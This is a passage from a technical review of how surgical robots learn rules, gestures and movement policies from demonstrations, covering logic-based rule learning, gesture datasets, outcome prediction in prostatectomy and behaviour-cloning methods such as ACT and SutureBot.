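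Finding the smallest automaton consistent with the recorded sequences is NP-hard, but this is a limited obstacle for surgery. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a computer can often search through small automata directly. The smallest automaton also may not be the one a surgeon would want. Finding some consistent automaton is easy, since one that accepts only the recorded sequences qualifies.

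Suppose a surgeon labels "clip, clip, cut" as good and "clip, cut" as bad. An automaton needs at least two states to separate them. With only two, each clip must switch it to the other state, so two clips return it to its starting state. Every two-state automaton that fits these labels therefore also permits a cut with no clips. If the surgeon labels that sequence as bad too, the smallest automaton that fits has three states. If the surgeon gives only good examples, the smallest has one state and permits every sequence.

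### Learning rules for a ring-transfer exercise

Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. *Inductive learning of answer set programs for autonomous surgical task planning* (Meli, Sridharan and Fiorini, 2021) applies it to a training exercise in which two robot arms move coloured rings onto pegs of the same colour. An arm that can reach a ring but not the matching peg has to pass the ring to the other arm at the centre of the board.

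The program takes background knowledge (the arms, objects and colours), a list of candidate rules and a set of examples. Each example pairs an action with the facts that held at that moment, such as which rings an arm could reach. The program returns the shortest set of rules that makes every positive example possible and every negative example impossible. In one scene, arm 1 moves to the red ring, which is a positive example. Arm 1 cannot reach the blue ring, so moving there is a negative example.

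Four recordings, by a human and the robot, gave 41 positive examples for the rules about when each action is allowed. The researchers added 33 negative examples, acting as an expert who watches the video and marks what the robot could not have done. In about 51 seconds, the program found rules equivalent to the handwritten ones, including "an arm with a closed gripper cannot move to a ring".

The rules about what each action causes were harder to learn. Meli and colleagues limited each rule to three conditions to keep the search short, and the program found no rule within that limit that covered every example of a ring ending up on a peg. Its partial rule worked when the colours matched but not when the operator had parked a ring on a grey peg. The researchers then added the partial rule to the background knowledge, which let the program use it in new rules and find the right one. They note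 that a higher limit would also have worked but would have required a larger search.

Some rules fitted the examples but were wrong. When the researchers left out the facts that did not hold, the program produced a rule that an arm arrives at a ring because it holds the ring a moment later, which reverses cause and effect.

The researchers then tested the rules in 1,000 simulated starting positions, and at first the robot could not find a plan in some of them. They traced the failures to three learned rules, removed those from the list of candidates and ran the program again. With the new rules, the robot found plans in nearly all cases. When the arms moved one at a time, it failed to find a plan within the 200-second limit in six positions with the handwritten rules and in one with the learned rules. In some groups of positions, the learned rules also cut the average planning time by 100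 seconds. The first set of rules had also been consistent with the recordings, and the researchers discovered that it was inadequate only by testing it in simulation.

### When software labels the actions

In the 2021 study the researchers needed labels for each action in the video. Meli and Fiorini replaced these labels with software that groups similar movements and gives each label a confidence. The examples could now be wrong, so the program no longer had to fit all of them. It minimised

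cost = length of the rules + total weight of the examples they fail to cover,

where an example's weight reflects the software's confidence in its label.

They recorded a person doing the exercise three times with a dVRK, each time from a different starting position. An earlier statistical method, they note, needed 80 recordings made under the same conditions. The program searched about 10,200 candidate rules for each action, and because that number is finite, Gold's theorem does not apply. They then compared the learned rules with handwritten ones in 1,000 random situations, using the F1 score. The score is 1 when the learned rules permit exactly the right actions, and it falls when they permit wrong actions or forbid right ones.

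The mean score was 0.88 when the labelling software used both the instruments' movements and the objects' positions, and 0.64 when it used only the movements. A third version scored 0.73. It used the better labels but ignored information about what had not happened, such as arm 2 staying still while arm 1 moved. One of its rules let an arm pull a ring off a peg whenever the arm was at the ring, even with its gripper open.

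Scores varied widely around the mean. Even in the best version, the rule for moving to a peg had a median score of only 0.40. In the version that used movements alone, the program returned no rule for moving to a ring because it found none worth adding, so Meli and Fiorini added a rule that moving to a ring is always possible. This rule is consistent with every demonstration, but it permits almost anything.

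A person then supervised the robot in a simulator, approving or rejecting each action before the robot performed it. The rules had a mean score of 0.88 and the task involved plastic rings rather than tissue, yet the person rejected 13 of 42 proposed actions (31%) as wrong or useless. The program revised its rules after each rejection, and Meli and Fiorini report that the mean score rose to 0.93. However, the eleven medians they list average only 0.87, because one of them fell from 1.00 to 0.29, so it is unclear whether the rules improved overall.

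*Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) covers tasks such as sorting and block assembly. It describes this use of logic programming as relatively underexplored.

### Inferring limits from detours

A surgeon's detour can provide the negative examples that recordings lack. Suppose the surgeon wants the shortest safe path to a target but takes a 46 mm path when the straight one is 40 mm. Then some part of the straight path must be off limits, though we can't tell which. If the surgeon took the longer path only to get a better view, the whole straight path may have been safe.

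*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) proves that a computer inferring in this way can be sure a point is unsafe only if the point is near the edge of the unsafe region. In the cases the proof covers, if the region is thick enough, the part the computer infers never includes safe points. But a robot that avoids only that part could still enter the rest of the unsafe region.

Near a blood vessel, it is safer for a robot to treat a point as unsafe unless the demonstrations imply otherwise. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) considers every constraint consistent with the demonstrations, and counts a point as guaranteed safe only if all those constraints allow it. An earlier paper, *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020), applies the same test when it is also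 uncertain what the demonstrator was trying to minimise.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) infers what is safe without any assumption about shortcuts. It plots each demonstration as a point given by its feature expectations, the average totals that Abbeel and Ng used. It then draws the smallest convex region around all the points, like a rubber band around pins. If every demonstration is safe and the safety limits apply to those averages, any policy whose averages fall inside the region is also safe.

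Whether this helps with the vessel depends on the features. If the only feature is sideways position, the points −5 and +5 give a region that includes 0, where the vessel is. The guarantee does not cover this case, because "stay out of the middle" is not a limit on an average. If the feature is time in contact with the vessel, the value is zero for both groups of surgeons, and the region excludes a path through the middle. But if one surgeon touched the vessel for two seconds, the region would include contact of up to two seconds.

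### Rules about order and time

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. They let us write rules such as "no cut until both clips are on" or "always stay at least c millimetres from the vessel" as formulas that a computer can check against a recording. To infer such a specification, a program can fill templates with different actions and numbers, test each formula on the recordings and keep those that hold in all of them. Many of the remaining formulas will be trivial, so the program also needs to rank formulas higher if they rule out more behaviour.

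For a distance limit, the strictest value of c consistent with the recordings is the smallest clearance in any of them. If the closest approaches in three recordings were 5.0, 6.1 and 4.2 mm, c is 4.2 mm. A fourth recording with a false reading of 0.5 mm would lower c to 0.5 mm and remove most of the protection, and further recordings cannot raise it again. This is a serious weakness when positions are estimated from video, because the estimates can be wrong by several millimetres.

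A program can also mistake a habit for a requirement. If every recorded surgeon happens to rinse the area before clipping, "no clip until rinsed" holds in every recording. Written sources can help, because a textbook can state a prohibition that no recording shows. Meli and Fiorini cite work by Bombieri and colleagues (2023) that translates written descriptions of surgical procedures into temporal-logic templates.

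### One clip or two

Suppose that in nine of ten demonstrations the surgeon places two clips on the side of the duct that stays in the patient, and in the tenth only one. A program scores each rule by adding its length to a penalty for each demonstration it doesn't fit, much as Meli and Fiorini's program does. The rule "place two clips" has one condition, so it scores 1 plus one penalty. A rule with an exception, such as "place two clips, but one if the duct is short", scores 3 with no penalty because it fits all ten demonstrations.

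| Rule | Cost at a penalty of 1 | Cost at a penalty of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two clips | 2 | 6 |
| Two clips, with an exception | 3 | 3 |

The program chooses the simple rule at a penalty of 1 and the exception at a penalty of 5, switching at 2. The choice also depends on the number of recordings. With 100 demonstrations, ten of which have a single clip on a short duct, the simple rule's total is 11 even at a penalty of 1, so the program chooses the exception although the proportion of single-clip cases is the same. That is reasonable if the ten cases are independent, but not if one surgeon with a bad habit made all ten recordings.

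Neither penalty can show whether the surgeon in the tenth case saw that the duct had no room for a second clip or forgot to place one. To treat that case as an exception, the program also needs a condition that picks it out. If the data include the duct's length, the condition it finds may be the real reason. Otherwise, the program may use a coincidence, such as the camera angle, which can't be tested with a single case.

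Weighting recordings by confidence in their labels doesn't solve this either. It reduces the influence of recordings in which the software labeled the surgeon's actions with low confidence, but a clear video of a surgeon forgetting a clip would still get a high weight.

### Whether to tolerate exceptions

The best argument for demanding exact consistency is that conflicts are informative. The program in the ring exercise had to cover every example, so it failed when limited to three conditions, and the researchers could then fix that limit. A more tolerant program might have treated the grey-peg examples as noise and returned a rule that works only when the colours match. The surgical equivalent of the grey peg is a patient with unusual anatomy, for whom the majority's technique may be wrong. When there are only a few careful demonstrations by experts, it makes sense to assume that each was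 done that way for a reason.

That assumption is less likely to hold as the number of recordings grows. If each recording has a 2% chance of containing an error, and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 recordings contain none is 13%, so a model that fits all 100 has probably learned at least one error. For a distance limit, a single error may make the rule useless. Tolerating some errors avoids this, but the empty rule for moving to a ring shows that a tolerant program can also disregard all the examples.

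Whether the program should tolerate exceptions or fit every recording exactly depends on how often a conflicting recording is a mistake, which the program cannot determine from the recordings alone. If the conflict is about style, tolerating exceptions does little harm. For a safety limit, neither approach is good enough on its own, since the majority may be wrong about a rare patient and an exact fit may loosen the limit to match the worst recording. A sensible compromise is to let the program tolerate exceptions while it searches, then have a surgeon review every demonstration that breaks the chosen rule, which would mean watching one video in the case of the ten clip recordings.

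## Recordings of surgeons: finding steps and techniques in the data

A program can check a rule such as "no cut before the clips are on" only if the data are labeled to show where clipping ends and cutting begins. Raw kinematic data have no such labels. A person can add them while watching the video, or a program can try to infer them from the movement.

### JIGSAWS and the surgeon left out

At the scale of individual movements, researchers usually describe surgery in gestures, which are short, purposeful movements such as pushing a needle through tissue. Much of the work on recognising gestures uses JIGSAWS (the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set), which Gao and colleagues released in 2014. Eight surgeons, from novices to experts, used a da Vinci to practise three tasks on the bench: suturing, knot tying and passing a needle through small hoops. They did each task about five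 times. The 103 recordings combine video with kinematic data taken 30 times a second, and each gesture has one of 15 labels. In *End to end AI system for surgical gesture sequence recognition* (2026), Li, Matsumoto and colleagues point out that JIGSAWS has no dissection gestures, such as peeling and spreading tissue, which are more common in real operations.

Researchers usually test a program on JIGSAWS in one of two ways. They hold back one attempt by every surgeon and train on the rest, or they hold back every attempt by one surgeon and repeat this for each of the eight. Accuracy is usually lower in the second test because surgeons differ in speed, needle grip and preferred hand, and the program hasn't trained on any attempts by the surgeon it is tested on. Only the second test indicates how well the program would do with a new surgeon.

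That second figure is also less certain than you might expect from 103 recordings, because it is an average over only eight people. If a program labels 80% of the gestures correctly for seven surgeons and 40% for the eighth, the average is 75%, which doesn't match the result for any of them. Only two of the eight were experts, so when one expert is left out, the program has only the other to learn from.

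### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model treats the gesture as a hidden state that the computer has to infer from the readings. It uses the probability that each gesture follows another and the probability that each gesture produces a given kind of reading. The computer can estimate both by counting how often each happens in labelled recordings.

Suppose there are only two gestures, pushing the needle and pulling the thread, and each reading shows only whether the instrument is slow or fast. Pushing gives a slow reading 80% of the time, and pulling does 30% of the time. The surgeon continues the same gesture from one reading to the next 90% of the time. Now suppose the readings are slow, fast, slow. If the surgeon was pushing throughout, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 for the readings, times 0.9 × 0.9 for continuing the gesture, or about 0.10. If the surgeon switched to pulling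 and back, it is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 times 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.004. The model therefore labels the fast reading as pushing too. If one slow reading is followed by three fast ones, a switch to pulling after the slow reading is about five times as likely as pushing throughout.

This helps with jerky human movement, but the basic model stores only the current gesture, so it can't distinguish one placed clip from two unless the engineer makes "first clip" and "second clip" separate states.

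Manrique-Cordoba, Martorell-Llobregat and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Learning Using HMM*, used the same kind of model to reproduce a path. Ten people each moved a tool up to an obstacle, across it and down the other side three times, pressing lightly at a marked point. A force sensor under the platform recorded how hard they pressed. The researchers first reduced each recording to the points where it bends or changes most. One path of 53 points shrank to 15 when they used position alone and to 44 when they added velocity, force and torque. The hidden states were coded combinations of these measurements, and the observed value was how much of the movement was complete.

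The reconstructed path had an error of 0.29 mm with force data and 0.44 mm without, which supports recording force as well as motion. But everyone followed the same prescribed path on a bench, so there was no choice of technique to discover.

### Transition state clustering

Labelling every gesture by hand is slow, so some programs work without labels. According to *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021), these methods mostly find where one movement ends and the next begins, and people still name the movements. In *Unsupervised Trajectory Segmentation for Surgical Gesture Recognition in Robotic Training*, Despinoy, Bouget and colleagues (2015) reported an average match of 81.9% with manual gesture labels when their process ran fully automatically.

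A single recording has many changes of motion that mean nothing, such as a pause or a second try at a grasp. Transition state clustering, which Krishnan, Garg and colleagues introduced in 2015, keeps the changes that recur across recordings. Berkeley Automation's *Transition State Clustering* describes each demonstration as a noisy record of a system that follows one simple law of motion for a while and then switches to another. In outline, the method works like this:

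1. Cut each recording into short overlapping windows and group the windows by the movement they contain.
2. Mark a transition wherever one window belongs to a different group from the window before it.
3. Pool the transitions from all the recordings and cluster those that happen at similar places and times. The number of clusters is not fixed in advance.
4. Discard clusters that contain transitions from too few of the recordings.

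If ten surgeons slow down and turn the instrument at the edge of the duct, those ten transitions form a cluster and the program puts a boundary there. If only one surgeon drops the needle and picks it up, that transition falls outside any cluster and the program discards it. Discarding isolated transitions handles the dropped ring in Meli and Fiorini's recordings, but it would also remove the transition if only one surgeon stopped to deal with an unexpected vessel.

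The cut-off in the last step strongly affects how many steps the program finds. If the program detects each real transition 95% of the time and keeps only clusters with a transition from every recording, it has a 60% chance of keeping a real boundary with ten recordings, but only 8% with fifty. More data would then leave fewer steps, so a large collection needs a looser cut-off.

Krishnan, Garg and colleagues tried the method on 67 JIGSAWS recordings, using some visual features marked by hand. It found 83% of the needle-passing segments and 73% of the suturing segments that human experts had identified. A mismatch is not necessarily the program's mistake, because experts may divide a movement into more segments than can be distinguished in the motion itself. The method assumes that surgeons perform the steps in roughly the same order. Researchers still use it, for example in *Task segmentation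 based on transition state clustering for surgical robot assistance* (2024).

### SWIRL: a reward for each segment

Once a program has found the boundaries between segments, it can infer a goal for each segment instead of one goal for the whole task. *SWIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) did this by combining transition state clustering with inverse reinforcement learning. Each segment has its own reward for moving towards the next transition, and the robot practises by trial and error to earn these rewards.

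In a simple version, the robot loses points for its distance from the centre of the next transition region, and loses more in directions where the demonstrators varied little:

reward = −Σ (xⱼ − mⱼ)² / vⱼ,

where xⱼ is the robot's position along direction j, mⱼ is the centre of the region and vⱼ is the variance in the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrators' sideways positions had a standard deviation of 1 mm and their heights one of 5 mm. A robot that is 2 mm off to the side loses 4 points, while one that is 2 mm too high loses 0.16. The method thus reads consistency as importance. That's often right, but surgeons may also have kept to a narrow line because all the recorded patients had the same anatomy, and then the reward penalises the robot for adapting to a different one.

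The robot also has to complete the segments in order. *HIRL* (2016), an earlier paper on the same idea, explains that if the only safeguard is a reward at the end of each segment, the robot can pursue the rewards in the wrong order. SWIRL adds a count of the transition regions reached so far to the robot's description of its situation. The robot can earn the reward for segment three only after it has completed segments one and two. This takes little computation, but it requires every demonstration to succeed and to visit the regions in the same sequence. Gallbladder removal doesn't meet that requirement, because the order of some steps varies.

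Much of the testing used a simulated car that had to park between two obstacles. Parking suits the method because a car that pulls up badly will miss the space when it reverses. Krishnan and colleagues report that SWIRL reached a success rate of about 60%, similar to that of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in a third of the time-steps. SWIRL needed a fifth as many demonstrations as a policy trained directly on the recorded actions.

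In another parking test, such a directly trained policy failed under distribution shift. After 100 demonstrations, it parked successfully 95% of the time. When the researchers altered the car so that turning right also made it speed up slightly, the policy never succeeded, because it drove into an obstacle. The demonstrations came from a motion-planning program, so they were tidier than any surgeon's.

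Krishnan and colleagues also used a da Vinci to test how well SWIRL generalizes from demonstrations of straight cuts to curved cuts. This is closer to surgery, but going from a straight line to a curve on a sheet is a much smaller change than going to a patient whose duct and artery positions are reversed.

### Camera strategies mined from video

In keyhole surgery, an assistant often holds the camera, and a good one follows unwritten conventions. In *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover these conventions from surgical video.

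Their software first looks for three kinds of event: an instrument working on tissue, the camera moving closer or further away, and the view getting worse because of smoke or a dirty lens. It detects instrument work by comparing movement of the tissue near the instrument with movement in the rest of the image, so that it doesn't mistake the patient's breathing for the instrument's effect. It then links events that happen close together in time or have similar features, including how the camera responded, and sorts them into clusters. Each cluster becomes a strategy with a typical direction of camera movement. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, learns to predict the strategy and direction from the live image, and a conventional controller sets how far the camera moves.

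The software's event detection had an F1 score of 0.86 against surgeons' annotations. The clusters had a purity of 0.81, so about four in five events belonged to the type that experts saw most often in their cluster. On silicone phantoms and pig tissue, the robot's centring error was 35% lower than that of junior surgeons, and it reduced shaking by 62%. The shaking figure is weak evidence for the mined strategies, since a motorised holder without any strategy would also shake less than a tired hand. The centring result is more relevant, although older tracking systems also keep an instrument in the middle of the picture.

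Zhou and colleagues say that some camera adjustments depend on the surgeon's intent and cannot be inferred reliably from vision alone. They added a speech channel so the surgeon can tell the robot which adjustment to make.

### Gestures and recovery after prostate surgery

None of these methods measures whether the technique was good for the patient. To judge that, researchers need to know what happened after the operation. A group led from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, has studied this in robotic removal of the prostate for cancer. The nerves needed for erections run in a bundle along the prostate, and in the nerve-sparing step the surgeon tries to separate the bundle from the prostate without damaging it. The patient may not know for a year whether this worked.

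*Surgical gestures as a method to quantify surgical performance* began this line of work with 34,323 gestures from 80 operations at two centres. Patients recovered more often when surgeons did less cutting with heat and more peeling and pushing. A later study, *Surgical performance metrics for 1 year patient reported outcomes after radical prostatectomy* (Heard, Ghaffar and colleagues, 2025), found that the odds of recovery were 1.66 times as high for each 0.1 increase in peel/push gestures (95% interval 1.18 to 2.39). For a patient with a 35% chance of recovery, a 0.1 increase would correspond to a 47% chance.

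People had labelled those gestures by hand, but Li and colleagues automated the labelling with a system called Frame-to-Outcome. It takes 16 frames of video at a time and gives each frame a probability for each of ten gestures. A second program finds the moments when these probabilities shift, which turns the frames into a sequence of gestures lasting about two seconds each. The software then calculates 2,484 features of that sequence, such as total time spent peeling, and a third program uses them to predict recovery at 12 months.

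The data were 294 videos of 23 surgeons at four centres, with 29 in the test set. The system's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.80. This is the probability that, when scoring frames for a gesture, the system gives a higher score to a frame that shows the gesture than to one that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The system did best on clipping (0.92) and worst on movements by the bedside assistant (0.71).

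Li and colleagues divided the videos randomly into training and test sets. Each video shows the left or right side of one operation, so videos of the same patient can appear in both sets. Nearly every surgeon also appears in both. This corresponds to the easier of the two JIGSAWS tests. They also trained the system on a tenth of the training videos, about 24, and took the AUC of 0.70 as a sign that it could adapt to hospitals with little data. But the test videos came from the same four centres, so this measures the effect of having less data and doesn't test the system at a new hospital.

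The recovery analysis included only the 138 patients who had videos of both sides. Predictions based on the system's gestures were right for 79% of them, and predictions based on human labels for 75%, but the intervals were wide (67% to 91% for the system). In *AI model predicts patient outcomes from surgical gestures*, Heard, Deo and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related group in which 35% recovered, so predicting "no recovery" for everyone in that group would be right 65% of the time.

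Cedars-Sinai's *AI System Reads Surgical Videos to Predict Patient Recovery* says the system can forecast recovery as well as annotations by human experts can. That fairly summarizes the two percentages, but the comparison probably overstates how well the software performs. The 138 patients account for at least 276 videos and the test set held only 29, so most of the gesture sequences very likely came from videos the system had trained on.

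To see which gestures mattered, Li and colleagues ranked all 2,484 features by how strongly they were associated with recovery. The top 50 from the system and the top 50 from the human labels had 25 features in common, and the direction of the association matched for all 25. This is good evidence that the system and the raters describe the same operations in a similar way, but weaker evidence that the features affect recovery. Even if no gesture was related to recovery, about 124 features would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, and many of the same chance associations would appear in both lists because the patients are the same.

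### Would copying the gesture help?

Peeling can be associated with recovery without causing it. Suppose half the patients have easy anatomy and recover 50% of the time, and half have difficult anatomy and recover 20% of the time, however much the surgeon peels. Suppose also that surgeons peel a lot in 80% of the easy cases and 20% of the difficult ones. Then 44% of the patients with a lot of peeling recover, compared with 26% of the others, even though a robot that peeled more would not improve anyone's recovery.

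The real data have such differences. *Computer vision for evaluating retraction of the neurovascular bundle during nerve-sparing prostatectomy* compares 32 patients who recovered with 32 who didn't. Those who recovered were five years younger on average (60.7 against 65.7), and more of them had had the nerves fully spared (30 against 27).

Bleeding is another likely cause. Li and colleagues found that patients did worse when surgeons often went from peeling to coagulation, which seals vessels with heat, and they suggest that this reflects bleeding. If so, the bleeding may have led to the worse outcomes, and coagulation may have been the correct response to it. A robot trained to avoid the gestures associated with poor recovery might then fail to seal a bleeding vessel.

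Li and colleagues write that frequent use of energy increases the risk of poor function, but their study design cannot show causation. Heard and colleagues more carefully say that they cannot yet assess whether the gestures cause the outcome. To get closer to an answer, they labelled where each gesture happened and what it was for, in 147 patients of 26 surgeons at five centres. With gestures alone, their model's AUC for recovery was 0.78. Adding the location raised it to 0.80, and adding the purpose raised it to 0.85.

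These gains are uncertain. The test set had only 29 patients, an estimated ten of whom recovered, and the interval for the best model's AUC runs from 0.71 to 0.96. That interval comes from retraining the model 5,000 times and testing it on the same patients, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of patients. Adding age and other clinical facts didn't raise the AUC, although age was strongly associated with recovery. One explanation is that the gestures already reflect the patient's age and anatomy, which would make them a poor guide to what a robot should copy.

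The "purpose" in this study, such as "release the nerve bundle", is also the rater's reading of the video. It doesn't explain why the surgeon peeled there instead of cutting. Heard and colleagues list the surgeon's intention among the information still missing. Researchers could ask surgeons to explain their choices while watching the recording. But to find out whether a gesture helps, researchers would have to change it, for example by randomly assigning surgeons to different techniques and following the patients for a year.

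### Disagreement between raters, and few surgeons

Gesture labels depend on conventions as well as on what happened. Li and colleagues' raters marked only the end of each gesture and treated the next one as starting at that instant. When both hands moved at once, they labelled only the dominant hand. A robot needs both hands, so a policy built on these labels would have no labels for what the other hand was doing. The researchers also excluded six rare classes, which together made up 3% of all gestures and included "ineffective motion". Dropping classes with so few examples makes sense, but failed movements are among the few negative examples in recordings of good surgery.

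Heard and colleagues trained four raters until their agreement reached at least 0.80. One rater then labelled each video, which took about 90 minutes. If 0.80 means that four labels in five match, two raters would differ on about 90 of the 446 gestures in a typical operation. A program trained on one rater's labels partly learns that rater's habits, and its labels can differ from the rater's without being wrong. If two raters labelled even a tenth of the videos, the software's errors could be compared with the rate of human disagreement on the final data.

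Extra labels can't make up for a shortage of surgeons. In Li and colleagues' data, each surgeon and each centre contributed between about 10 and 140 videos, so one surgeon or one hospital may account for nearly half of the 294. If that surgeon peels a lot and also sees younger patients, peeling will be associated with recovery in the dataset. The surgeons in Heard and colleagues' study were unusually experienced, with a median of 2,000 earlier operations of this type, and what works for them may not work for a robot with coarser control. Leaving out one surgeon or one centre at a time would at least show whether the gestures that predict recovery in one surgeon's patients also predict it in another's.

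## Bench and simulator trials: copying surgeons' movements

A robot can copy a surgeon's movement without identifying the gesture or assessing whether it helps the patient. Researchers first tried this on tasks that follow the same path every time. In *Superhuman performance of surgical tasks by robots using iterative learning*, van den Berg and colleagues (2010) guided the arms of a research robot by hand through a figure of eight and a two-handed surgical knot.

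The researchers treated each recording as a noisy copy of one ideal path. People speed up and slow down at different moments, so the computer first lined the recordings up in time and then estimated the path that best fit them all. If each recording strays from the ideal by about 2 mm at random, the average of nine strays by about 0.7 mm, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings. The estimate can therefore be smoother than any of the recorded movements.

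The robot then repeated the path at gradually increasing speeds. A fast arm lags and overshoots at the turns, but in much the same way each time, so the computer could measure the error in one run and correct the commands for the next. The final movements were 7 to 10 times faster than the best human-guided ones. That comparison probably overstates the robot's advantage, since guiding a robot's arms through a knot is slower than tying the knot directly.

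The method needs the thread to start where it did in the recordings, and all the recordings to follow the same technique. If the recordings mix two techniques, the estimate can fall between them, as it did in the vessel example. In a later Berkeley project, researchers studied demonstrations and then wrote a program of movements, each starting when the sensor readings met a certain condition. According to Robohub's *Autonomous robot surgery on deformable tissue phantoms*, the robot removed fragments from artificial tissue in 96% of 50 trials and cut a circle out of a sheet in 70% of 20 trials.

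Hand-built systems can be very precise, but they often struggle with new situations and with recovering from errors, as Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SutureBot*. Most recent projects instead use behaviour cloning, in which a neural network learns the whole step from camera image to movement.

### Chunks, noise and language

The simplest cloned policy computes one small movement from each camera image. At 30 images a second, a ten-second task takes 300 such movements. Pauses in the demonstrations also cause trouble. If a surgeon hovers over a needle for a second before grasping it, most of the recorded images of a hovering gripper are paired with no movement, so the robot may hover forever.

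Action chunking reduces both problems by predicting many movements at once. The best-known version is ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers). In the ACT policy that Chen and colleagues trained, each chunk has 60 movements and covers two seconds. The robot carries out the first 20, then uses a new camera image to predict the next chunk. A chunk can include both the pause and the grasp that follows it. But the robot moves for two-thirds of a second at a time without reacting to what the camera shows.

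During training, a diffusion policy learns to remove random noise that has been added to recorded movements. To produce a chunk, the policy starts with pure noise and cleans it up in several steps until a plausible movement remains. In the vessel example, the path passes the vessel on whichever side the noise happens to start, so the policy can follow one technique instead of averaging the two. These steps take time, however.

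Flow matching is closely related to diffusion. Su and colleagues explain that the network learns which direction to go at each point on the path from noise to a valid chunk of movements. No randomness is added along the path, so the same image and starting noise always give the same movements.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) add a large network already trained on images and text, and often on recordings of many other robots. Researchers then train it further on surgical demonstrations. The input includes a written instruction, such as "pick up the needle", so one policy can learn several tasks. The most common VLA in surgical studies is π0 (pi-zero), which uses flow matching to produce movements. It has about 3.5 billion adjustable parameters, compared with about 52 million in a typical ACT policy.

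### Why the dVRK needs relative movements

A policy can output either a position ("go to this point") or a change of position ("go 10 mm to the right"). Positions work well on a robot that can measure its gripper's location precisely. Kim, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)* that policies that output positions often fail on the da Vinci, because its joint measurements are imprecise.

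If the robot reports its gripper 4 mm too far to the left during the recordings, and 3 mm too far to the right after someone repositions the arm, a policy that has learned the needle's reported position will miss the needle by 7 mm. A relative movement avoids this because it is the difference between two reported positions. Both contain the same 4 mm error, so the error cancels out.

The error cancels exactly only if it stays the same throughout the movement. If the robot's estimate of direction is off by 5°, a 10 mm movement ends 0.9 mm from where it should. The policy has to correct such errors using new camera images, so it depends heavily on what the cameras capture. Kim and colleagues report that cameras on the robot's wrists improved performance considerably.

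SRT used ACT to produce the movements, according to *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (2025). With relative movements, the robot could do its three tasks, which were lifting tissue, picking up a needle and handing it to the other gripper, and tying a knot. Policies trained on absolute positions failed because the arms' errors had changed between training and use. Haworth et al. and Chen et al. both later adopted relative movements.

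### How small errors build up

A cloned policy trains on situations that a competent person got into. A mistake may put it in a situation that no recording covers, where another mistake is more likely.

Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy chooses a wrong movement with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in familiar situations. In the worst case, every movement after the first mistake is also wrong. A mistake at the first step then spoils T steps, one at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong movements is at most

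ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

For T = 200 and ε = 0.001, that is about 20. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a simpler, looser limit of T²ε, which gives 40. Under either formula, a task twice as long can have about four times as many wrong movements.

In 2011, they and Gordon published a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The policy runs, an expert gives the right movement for each situation it reached, and the researchers add these answers to the training data and train again. After several rounds, the data include the situations that follow the policy's own mistakes. If each mistake then takes only about one step to correct, the limit falls to Tε, or 0.2 in the example, where ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches.

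That condition matters in surgery. If a dropped needle takes 50 steps to recover from, the limit is 50 times as high, or 10. If the robot cuts the wrong duct, no later movement can undo it, and DAgger's guarantee is of little use. All these figures are worst cases, and a real policy may drift back on course by itself.

It's hard for a surgeon to say what they would have done at each of hundreds of moments while a robot is moving. In a simpler procedure, Haworth and colleagues ran an early policy, noted where it usually failed, set the robot up in those positions and recorded a person recovering from them. These recoveries make up 454 of their 1,890 demonstrations.

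Errors also compound across the steps of an operation. The part of gallbladder surgery that SRT-H performs has seventeen steps. If a robot succeeded at each step 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all seventeen 84% of the time. At 95% per step, it would complete all seventeen 42% of the time.

Even this calculation can be too optimistic. In *SurgicAI*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained policies to suture in a simulator, dividing the task into five stages: grasping the needle, placing it at the entry point, inserting it, handing it over and pulling it out. Their best method combined cloning with trial and error, and its policies for the separate stages succeeded about 90% to 100% of the time. If the stages were independent, the full sequence should have worked about 80% of the time, but it worked less often than that.

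| Stages in a row | One policy for everything | A separate policy for each stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp and place | 64% | 88% |
| … and insert | 40% | 72% |
| … and hand over | 24% | 60% |
| … and pull out | 15% | 52% |

The full sequence worked 52% of the time with separate policies and 15% with a single one. When Wu and colleagues tested a stage alone, they started it from a position within a range they had chosen, but in the full sequence it started wherever the previous stage had left the needle. They had widened the starting ranges to allow for this, but evidently not enough. Their policies also received the exact position of every object from the simulator. When policies worked from images instead, the best success rate for grasping was 35%.

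A robot can limit the damage by looking again sooner. Su and colleagues had their policy generate each chunk twice, from two slightly different samples of noise. Where the two versions agree, the robot carries out the movements. Where they start to diverge, it stops, takes a new image and predicts again. (The same disagreement might also serve as an alarm that the policy is about to fail.)

Su and colleagues tested this on a two-armed bench robot, with 20 attempts per task. Without the early stop, a VLA called π0.5 reached the needle every time, picked it up in 85% of attempts and passed it to the other gripper in 55%. The early stop raised the last figure to 60%, or one more success. On a soft artificial tissue, where the robot had to lift a marked spot and cut it off, the early stop raised the success rate from 55% to 80%. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 18%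 of the time. In a smaller comparison on cutting, the early stop gained one success in ten over the best of several fixed numbers of movements. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing a sensible chunk length.

### SutureBot, stage by stage

Haworth and colleagues built SutureBot as a standard test for suturing on a dVRK, because no one had yet shown a complete autonomous suture outside a simulator. Their system uses one network to select the next task from the images and a second to produce the movements. A person marks on the screen where the needle should enter and exit.

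They divided the suture into three tasks and recorded each separately on a practice pad.

- Needle pickup (628 demonstrations). The left gripper takes the needle and hands it to the right one, within 120 seconds.
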